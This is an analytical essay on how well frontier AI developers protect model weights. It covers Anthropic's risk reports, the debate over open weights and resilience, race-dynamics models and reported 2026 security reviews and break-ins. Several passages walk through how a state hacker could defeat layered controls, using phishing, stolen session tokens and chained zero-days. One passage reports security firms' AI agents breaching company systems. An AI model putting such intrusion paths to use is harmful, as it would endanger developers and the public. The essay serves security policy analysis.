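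Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and its riskier internal ones. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, it must explain the comparison, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees its mission, must both approve the report. These rules make it harder to use rivals as a casual excuse, but Anthropic still writes the report and chooses what to remove from the public version. The policy guarantees an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the company has removed significant information.

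Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite negatively but became more positive. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act, but a report that admits the danger and defends the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will weaken their promises without publishing anything comparable.

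In changing their minds, they gave particular weight to the risk reports and to the company's new public list of safety goals, which they thought made its plans and reasoning more transparent. They also considered the alternatives, which were for Anthropic to keep its promise and fall behind, or to keep it on paper and use the exception when the time came. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of what it would do. Even so, they thought it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before releasing the most capable models. Neither would have set it back much against its rivals. This is a strong criticism, because the collective-action argument only justifies skipping measures that would make a company fall behind.

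They also argued that a company that blames a lack of collective action should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since pushed harder, proposing federal legislation in November 2026 that would include outside testing and limits on the pace of development. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei favours stopping companies from training and releasing new models until they have matching safeguards, because this would reward them for building safeguards sooner.

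The delay in that headline is a small test of the argument. Without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic held back a new model because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and restricted employees' use of the model while it improved its monitoring. It said it might extend the delay in January. OpenAI has also accepted trade-offs for safety, including new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin. Frontier developers can evidently adopt more protection than a strict reading of the collective-action argument would suggest. But six weeks is short compared with the years that SL5 might take, and no frontier developer has yet tried a delay lasting years.

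## The case that guarding models matters less than preparing society

Some researchers expect dangerous abilities to become widely available whatever one company does. They therefore think protecting models matters less than either people who want developers to stop until they are secure or people who want careful developers to keep going believe. These researchers would put more effort into resilience, which Bengio and colleagues define as the ability of society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm.

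Two of these researchers, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, proposed resilience as a main defence against AI risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a research organisation built partly around the idea. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want protections beyond aligning models and keeping them from people who might misuse them.

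The announcement says little about why they expect this. Kapoor and Narayanan give a fuller argument in another 2026 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. It argues against government restrictions on what companies may release and does not discuss how well companies should guard their weights. But the reasoning applies to theft too, because stopping a thief achieves less if everyone will soon have a similar model.

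### What a few months are worth

Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck in AI. The core techniques are well known, and the two think rival states can match the frontier within months. Other people can use open-weight models or pay for access to closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore estimate that what the public can use is at most a few months behind the frontier. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

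If open-weight models trail the frontier by half a year, state-proof security seems hardly worth building, since a company might spend years on it to deny a thief a half-year head start. This argument is more convincing about criminals getting today's models than about a rival state getting the next one. A state that can steal each new model stays at the frontier instead of falling half a year behind by waiting for open-weight models. If the stolen model can automate AI research, half a year might decide the race that Aschenbrenner feared.

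The gap between open and closed models may also be wider than test scores suggest. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, says in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open models tend to catch up quickly on important benchmarks but cannot yet match the best closed models' reliability in varied situations. He is less certain about hacking, a single skill in which an open model might keep pace.

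Even a short delay is valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic gave them one in 2026 with Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. According to Just Security, Anthropic first released Mythos to about 50 industry partners through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences. War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, but that defenders had patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model had found.

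Suppose a model finds 10,000 serious flaws, and attackers will have a similar model in six months. Defenders who fix 1,000 flaws a month will fix 6,000 in that time, but at 50 a month they will fix only 300, and doubling the delay would add only 300 more. The low patching rate supports the claim that society has neglected resilience, but guarding models is still useful, and each month of delay would be more valuable if repairs were faster. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this, saying that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

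The argument from short leads would be much stronger if open-weight models reached Mythos's level on Anthropic's timetable while most of the serious flaws were still unpatched. It would be wrong if defenders had fixed the worst flaws by then, or if open-weight models fell years behind.

### The case for publishing weights

Some people welcome the spread of capable models. They had to defend this view in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 companies among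 the signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

The signers concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. But they expect attackers to use advanced AI anyway, and argue that defenders therefore "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect and simulate attacks. They also say that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give ordinary defenders abilities that only a few rich organisations would otherwise have.

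Many of the signers have a commercial interest in this. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open-weight models run on. But in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) make a similar case based on the history of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. They think models are safer when more engineers can examine them and correct unwanted behaviour.

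Fixing a flaw in an open-source program protects users who install the update, but publishing a safer version of a model does not stop attackers from using the old one, which weakens the comparison with software. Open release works best as a defence when the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, as in hacking, where a model that finds a flaw can also help fix it. It works less well in biology, because a model that helps someone make a virus more contagious does not also give hospitals a vaccine.

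Defenders can also get a powerful model without its weights becoming public, as Glasswing's 50 partners did. Those partners leave out nearly every school, hospital and small business, but developers could give many more defenders supervised access.

The two sides are closer than the letter might suggest. Anthropic did not sign it, but in *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) says the company has never advocated a ban, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. Lambert and Xu think open models that may reach frontier abilities are worth monitoring for security. The two sides still disagree about which abilities are too dangerous to publish, and Amodei wants tests before release to settle that.

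*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) links open-weight models to many incidents of misuse. This is concerning, but it does not show that the same people would have failed with a closed model. A better test would compare how fast defenders used a very capable open-weight model to fix flaws after its release with how fast attacks increased. If attacks rose first and stayed high, the case for open release would be much weaker.

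### What an attacker needs besides advice

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may make information easier to get, but point out that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and skills that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Society can make these other requirements harder to meet without restricting AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen.

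How much this protects people depends on how many steps a model helps with. If a plot has five steps and a novice has a 20 percent chance of completing each one, the plot succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. If a model raises the chance of completing one step to 80 percent, the plot is four times as likely to succeed but still fails almost every time. But if the model also coaches the novice through the laboratory work, and doubles the chance of completing every step to 40 percent, the plot succeeds about once in 100 attempts, 32 times as often as without the model.

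How much a model helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker lacks. A lone novice may have neither a laboratory nor the skill to use one. A well-funded group may have both and need only a rare expert's knowledge, which the model could supply. Amodei also worries that capable models might let people turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials. If he is right, controls on rare materials would not prevent this.

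Physical obstacles protect people less well against hacking. An attacker needs a computer and a way into the target system, and a model may help with most of the work of getting in. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay AI's effects on the economy. They recall that when computer viruses first spread, 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops.

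The physical obstacles also have gaps. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy DNA from companies with robust screening. That rule doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, who are the more likely attackers.

Uplift trials can test this argument if they include laboratory work as well as written plans. The argument would be stronger if novices using the best models, with the safeguards removed, kept failing at the same physical steps, and weaker if they began to complete those steps with ordinary purchases. Real attacks would also provide evidence, though they would do terrible harm. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack might happen, so investigators could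 compare the model's actual contribution with what researchers had expected.

### Defences that work against any model

A developer's security protects only its own models, and a thief can target a rival's instead. But a patch for a widely used program protects its users whether attackers use that developer's model, another company's, or none.

Kapoor and Narayanan take their main precedent from the early internet. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing patches, and society did not restrict computers. Software was also better than people at finding some kinds of flaw for years before language models arrived. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had the advantage of deeper access to the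 systems they were testing.

The same reasoning applies to disease. Better monitoring can detect an outbreak whether it comes from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or nature. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a biosecurity plan for the United States that covers monitoring, tracing an attack to its source, emergency response and stronger supply chains. It also covers prevention, with a chapter on the biological risks of AI models, so it treats resilience as an addition to safeguards.

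CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends cybersecurity help for open-source programmers, small businesses and the old control systems that run water and electricity supplies. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from this work.

That warning makes more sense for governments than for developers, because a government has to choose how to divide its money and attention. A company that saves money by neglecting its own security will probably spend it on chips rather than on a city's water system. The resilience argument is therefore a poor excuse for weak security at a developer with thin margins.

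The hardest problem in preparing society is how long it takes. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts at resilience "uneven and largely untested", and Amodei expects building biological defences to take years. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that governments have invested too little. They explain that a president can quickly restrict a few companies, but resilience requires laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which are difficult for the US government to arrange. They also expect a rough transition that puts schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

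Racing makes preparing society harder, because new abilities arrive sooner while legislatures and hospitals work at their usual speed. According to the Singapore Consensus, new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. Unless repairs increase by a similar amount, the list of known but unpatched flaws will grow. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a narrow window to prepare now, while threats are still fairly limited, and says that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern advanced AI. If defences take three years to build and dangerous abilities spread in six months, society needs to build defences faster and also slow the spread.

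Software patches and disease monitoring would also do little to prevent some of the dangers that worry supporters of strong security. Amodei's main fear, for example, is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America has and gain permanent military superiority.

Researchers could measure how much resilience achieves. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes choosing an outcome, such as how well a society copes with a forecast shock, and identifying the capacities that should affect it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies this idea to release decisions, so the same model might be acceptable in a well-prepared society but too dangerous in a poorly prepared one. Useful measures would include how long hospitals take to install an urgent patch and how many days people take to notice an outbreak in a drill. The case for resilience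 would be strong if those times fell below the months it takes open-weight models to catch up, and if well-prepared places suffered less from similar attacks. If the times barely fell after several years of serious spending, guarding the models would matter more than Kapoor and Narayanan suppose.

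## Whether competition is what makes protection thin

Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitor clauses are based on the idea that competition is a main reason for weak protection. If that is right, a rule that slowed every developer would solve much of the problem. But if developers would protect their models poorly even without rivals, protection would stay weak after the race slowed, and governments would have to require better protection or pay for it.

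### A race in which the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

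A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The last variable, *µ*, sets the range of capability, with each team's capability a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability, so cutting precautions decides the race.

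Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose two fully hostile teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.3, so it can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 without being overtaken. At 0.3, its score is 0.5, which the rival can match but not beat by dropping every precaution. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.4, its score would fall to 0.4, and the rival could win with a safety level just below 0.1. The leader therefore stays at 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the teams were less hostile, with *e* at 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6.

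The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more hostility never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. With more teams, the winner is then more likely to be very capable and so have no need to take risks. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', because they cut precautions most when they learn that they are weak or that a rival is close behind.

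### What theft does to the leader

The paper's formula can also be applied to theft, which the paper does not include. Suppose a spy copies everything the leader knows, so that both hostile teams have a capability of 0.8. Each can then win by being slightly less safe than the other, so both keep reducing their precautions until they take none, and the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 100 percent. A smaller leak that cut the lead to 0.1 would raise the chance to 90 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that spies could remove much of a leader's advantage without taking the weights. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that applies race models to spying, adds that spies probably also make competitors more hostile.

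In this illustration, the thief gains nothing if the leader knows about the theft, because the race then ends in certain disaster. If the theft is secret, the leader still believes it is 0.3 ahead and keeps its safety at 0.3, so the thief can win with a safety level just below that. The danger barely changes, but the thief becomes the likely winner, which is also a reason for a real spy to stay hidden.

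Better security could also encourage developers to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that if nobody can steal the winner's model, the winner keeps its lead for longer, so winning is worth more. It raises this only as a possibility and does not argue that security does more harm than good.

### When a safer technology makes people bolder

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled two states that can wait for a technology to become safer. Each state learns more about the technology over time, and at any stage it can hold off, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning the race but also carries the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states.

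In one example, hostility is fairly low and one state starts ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, neither state uses it, and if they draw level they use only the weaker version. Below about 17 percent, both use the most powerful version immediately. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using the most powerful version. Safety research has to cut the risk much further before it reduces the total danger. Very hostile rivals may already be using their most powerful versions, in which case making those versions safer reduces the danger.

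A better misuse classifier could likewise lead an AI developer to release a more dangerous model than it otherwise would. Protection would improve, but the safety margin would be no wider.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race is sometimes safer than one with a wide gap. A hostile laggard that is capable enough to win by cutting corners on safety will do so, and becomes more careful if it catches up. A weak or less hostile laggard takes no risks until it has caught up. A theft that closes the gap could therefore reduce the danger between two bitter and capable rivals, although in the earlier model it always increases the danger.

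Some experimental evidence supports the idea that developers who fall behind become reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move. This shows that competition can change people's choices, but players in an experiment have far less to lose than a company or a state.

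### Newer models, with security included

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much of the danger comes from racing. Gan models three developers as they advance from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing developers take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule on how much computing power they may devote to research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent.

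Gan attributes this difference to two causes. Developers compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Competition for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. Its share falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

These figures are weak evidence that competition is the main cause, because Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research and then set the strength of competition to produce that result. The catastrophe in the model is also a loss of control over AI, so the figures provide little evidence about theft or misuse. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to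 safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. In the model, even a rule that raised every developer's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent.

A companion paper, Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, models security directly. A rival six months behind the leader advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has learned. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. Gan represents better protection of algorithmic insights by halving diffusion, which lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 29 to 18 percent.

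Only about 4 of those 11 percentage points come from slowing the rival. The other 7 come from the leader pausing longer to do safety research, so a leader that bought better security and kept racing would lose most of the benefit. The numbers are illustrative and leave out the cost of the security. Diffusion also includes the spread of published research, which guarding a company's secrets does not stop.

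Secrecy can make an agreement to slow down harder to keep. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies whose new abilities stay hidden for a while. The longer the abilities stay hidden, the more tempting it is to break the agreement, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, not knowing about rivals reduced the danger, but the teams could not make agreements.

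### Reasons that need no rival

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals always chooses total safety, because the only drawback of precautions is that they slow it down. The model cannot show that racing is the main cause of poor protection, because it includes no other cause.

Another possible explanation for thin protection is that securing weights is too hard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls security against a superpower implausible and recommends defending against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders instead. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, uses the term "security doomer" for people who think that states will always get through, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he grants that attackers need to succeed only once and can spend enormous sums. Stuxnet, the computer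 worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost around $1 billion. But he thinks protecting weights is a worthwhile and realistic goal. Companies also lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have, as Bengio and colleagues note, and money cannot easily fix that.

The difficulty of building strong protection can explain why it takes years, but not why developers build dangerous models before the protection is ready. A developer with no rivals could delay its next model until then.

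The cost of security is harder to separate from racing. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that security strong enough to stop states would slow both safety and capabilities research a lot. This would delay the revenue of a developer without rivals, but it would cost a developer in a race much more, because customers and investors might leave for a rival.

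Even without competitors, a company may also spend too little on defence because other people suffer most of the harm from a breach. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a formula for the amount of defence that is best for a firm using AI. For each unit of AI, it is √(*λθ*) − 1, where *λ* is the size of the firm's loss from a breach and *θ* is the AI's capability. If *λθ* is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing. Suppose *λθ* is 4 when *λ* includes everyone's losses. One unit of defence for each unit of AI would then be best for society. But if the firm bears only a quarter of those losses, its own *λθ* is 1, and it buys no defence.

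Governments could correct this by requiring protection or by making companies pay for the harm that follows a breach. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) criticised the American government for championing light regulation while Chinese intelligence services were very likely targeting American laboratories. Weak regulation is only partly separate from competition as an explanation for thin protection. The government called the policy document Arnold was criticising *Winning the Race*, so competition between countries probably helps explain why the policy requires so little of companies.

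Poor management could also explain weak protection. Aschenbrenner complained in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay, that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than national defence projects. A company with low standards might not raise them even if it had no rivals.

### The commercial reason to guard secrets

Competition also gives developers a reason to improve security. A rival that obtained a company's weights or methods could sell a similar product without paying for the research. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to protect themselves from foreign spies, including OpenAI's reported hiring from the CIA.

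But a company's interests may differ from everyone else's. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of decisions to publish weights, points out that keeping a model closed protects subscription revenue and gives the developer data about its users, even if it does not improve security. Another company might gain by publishing its weights, for instance by undercutting a competitor's product, while misuse of the model harms other people.

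Developers probably have the least commercial incentive to protect against the most dangerous thieves. A developer loses customers if a competitor sells a copy of its model. If an intelligence service uses a copy for hacking, the developer may not lose any sales and may never find out. Some incentive remains, because a state could pass the model to its own companies. This fits Ladish's guess that self-interest might lead a company to reach SL3 or SL4 but not SL5.

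This incentive does less to support misuse safeguards, because a filter that blocks questions about pathogens protects no trade secret. The filter uses computing power and annoys some honest customers, and the company gains mostly a better reputation and less legal risk. Racing should therefore weaken misuse safeguards and shorten testing more than it weakens protection against theft.

### Cheap protections and comfortable leads

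The evidence suggests that racing is only part of the reason protection is weak. If it were the only reason, developers would already have every protection that takes little time to add, and those with a long lead would be well defended. The evidence on both points is incomplete.

Former officials who spoke to the Financial Times in December 2026 thought OpenAI and Anthropic could do much more. Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, said neither was fully at SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about risk, and that they should be required to do more. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the security assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

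The extreme difficulty of SL5 cannot explain a failure to reach SL3. Bengio and colleagues also think that companies could make some security improvements relatively quickly if they coordinated. But even SL3 takes money and time. A list of the measures each company lacks, with the cost of each and the delay it would cause, would be better evidence than an overall rating.

Leading the field has not made developers secure. OpenAI had the strongest public model for about a year after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, yet near the end of that period Ladish guessed that most AI companies were below SL3. Anthropic expected Mythos to stay ahead of rivals for months, yet its security still rated no higher than SL3 in December 2026. These cases count against the simplest version of the racing explanation, but a subtler version could still hold, because a leader that is unsure how long its lead will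 last may hurry as much as if it had none.

Security is also poor where there is no AI race. The contractors that lost the F-35 plans were not competing to release AI models, and Nvidia dominated its market when Lapsus$ broke in. Bengio and colleagues give another example, the infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Large organisations evidently fail to protect valuable secrets for reasons unrelated to an AI race. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that AI companies' security is also too weak for the most advanced models they use internally. Pressure to meet a launch date cannot explain that weakness, although companies do race to use such models in their own research.

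Some of Anthropic's conduct looks like a response to competitive pressure, such as its exemption of sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. The companies' competitor clauses are more direct evidence of that pressure. But companies have an interest in blaming their rivals, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a developer can sometimes wait despite competition.

Racing is probably the main reason developers build models before they can defend them against states. It explains less about why they fall short of SL3, since low standards and the lack of any legal requirement seem at least as important there. A law requiring every frontier developer to reach SL3 would help test this. If they all complied within a year without slowing down much, that would show they could have reached SL3 while racing.

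## How far leading developers are from stopping state hackers

In late 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably stop a capable state from stealing its weights. Outside reviewers, former officials and Anthropic itself agree on that. There is less agreement about whether the two companies have reached even SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

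The Financial Times first reported the security reviews that put both companies at or just below SL3 on 4 December, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the story, according to Faisal. Dozens of other outlets repeated the newspaper's report without confirming it independently.

Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House's National Security Council, thinks neither company is fully at SL3. She told the newspaper that even SL3 was "well below what you need" against a state like China. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), she says the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with them.

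Anne Neuberger, who wants stricter requirements for the companies, once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA). RAND thanked her as one of the experts who contributed to the 2024 report that introduced the scale, so her opinion is well informed but not wholly independent of RAND's.

Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating. An outsider cannot see how many employees can approve access to the weights, or whether an alarm goes off when someone starts copying a very large file. But a reviewer without access may rate a company too high as easily as too low, because forgotten copies and badly configured servers are also invisible from outside. Anthropic had also already conceded the main point about state hackers.

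### What Anthropic says about its own weights

Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* covers Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, which Anthropic protected under ASL-3. Anthropic says these protections are meant to stop most attackers outside government, such as cybercriminals and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. The report says that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most skilled state hackers would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

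The report lists ten notable security controls, several of which could work together to hinder a theft. Suppose a hacker tricks an engineer into typing a password into a fake login page. The hacker can't log in with the password alone, because login also requires a physical key that works only with the real site. The hacker could instead steal the digital token that keeps a privileged user logged in, but that user's session lasts only an hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks. Malicious software won't run on the engineer's laptop unless it is on a list of approved programs. To open the weights, the hacker needs a second employee's approval, and must then move terabytes of data through a connection with a speed limit.

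Most of these controls depend on software working as its makers intended. A zero-day is a flaw that the makers do not yet know about, so it has no patch. A state that combines several zero-days might take over the system that requests the second approval and bypass that step. RAND's SL4 puts the critical rules in hardware for this reason. Anthropic describes its limits on how fast data can leave as network-level restrictions, and does not publish the speeds allowed.

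Insiders are a separate weakness. ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic counts anyone who can request access as one. That could be many more people than those who work with the weights every day. Requiring a second person's approval helps against one dishonest engineer, but not if the engineer has a plausible reason for the request or an accomplice to approve it.

Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding and producing data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, so a thief could obtain a model that no customer could buy. The company still protected its weights only to ASL-3. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic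 Risk Report: August 2026*, considers this inadequate and thinks the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad".

Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a detailed reading by the security blog ai.rud.is, the company added that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets that higher bar. Faisal reports that the company says it is investing heavily to meet it.

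The August list contains the same ten kinds of control as the February list. Anthropic may have strengthened them, but readers cannot tell, because it redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. In February it marked a redaction on only one, the rule about a second approval. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses since then, or may only have begun to describe them more fully.

Anthropic expects defence to get harder. Its models run in the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and versions for the US government run in Amazon's classified clouds. A model needs its weights wherever it runs, so every new data centre is another place to guard, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic considers security uneven among the providers of its new computing power. Anthropic also expects attackers to improve faster than defenders as models get better. Stealing the weights also becomes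 more attractive if stricter identity checks and defences against distillation make it harder to copy a model's abilities by questioning it.

Anthropic's admission about itself is strong evidence, since a company has little reason to exaggerate how easily a state could steal from it. Its statement about other developers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic looks better if everyone shares the weakness. It also probably cannot inspect its rivals' systems, just as RAND could not inspect Anthropic's.

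### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

The reviews reported by the Financial Times cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are no evidence that Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta is better or worse protected. Anthropic's August statement puts every frontier developer below the same bar but doesn't rank them, so any one of them could be at SL2 or just short of SL4.

The whole industry depends on data centres that may be insecure. In April 2025 Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, who co-wrote *America's Superintelligence Project*, warned that thieves could steal or spy on models in the top AI data centres of the time, and that cheap attacks could put the sites out of action for months. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* adds that he and his co-author thought even the most advanced sites then under construction, including OpenAI's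 Stargate project, were probably vulnerable. Harris feared that companies would end up with dozens of sites that they could not refit to the necessary standard. If he is right, a developer with excellent software defences could still fall short of SL4 because of the buildings that house its computers. His warning predates most of 2026's construction, but buildings take much longer to change than software defences.

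Theft matters less to developers that publish their weights, as several leading Chinese companies and Meta have done, because anyone can download a model such as Kimi K3. But these developers may also have unpublished models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says it is "quite possible" that the Chinese have very good models in private, and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)). A secret Chinese model would need the same protection as an American one, and it would be just as hard to stop a thief from using it.

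### The break-ins of 2026

Outsiders got into both companies' systems in 2026, though none is known to have taken weights. OpenAI told the Financial Times that white-hat hackers, who break into systems to expose weaknesses, had reached its internal data with the help of Anthropic's software, according to Sputnik's *White Hat Hackers Breached OpenAI Using Anthropic's Software* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was only relaying the newspaper's report. This was probably the intrusion that the security company Hacktron carried out in July. "Internal data" can mean anything from trivial documents to source code, so it is hard to judge how serious the breach was without knowing which files the hackers could open.

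In October another security company, Cathedral, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the breach exposed no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its programme that rewards people for finding flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

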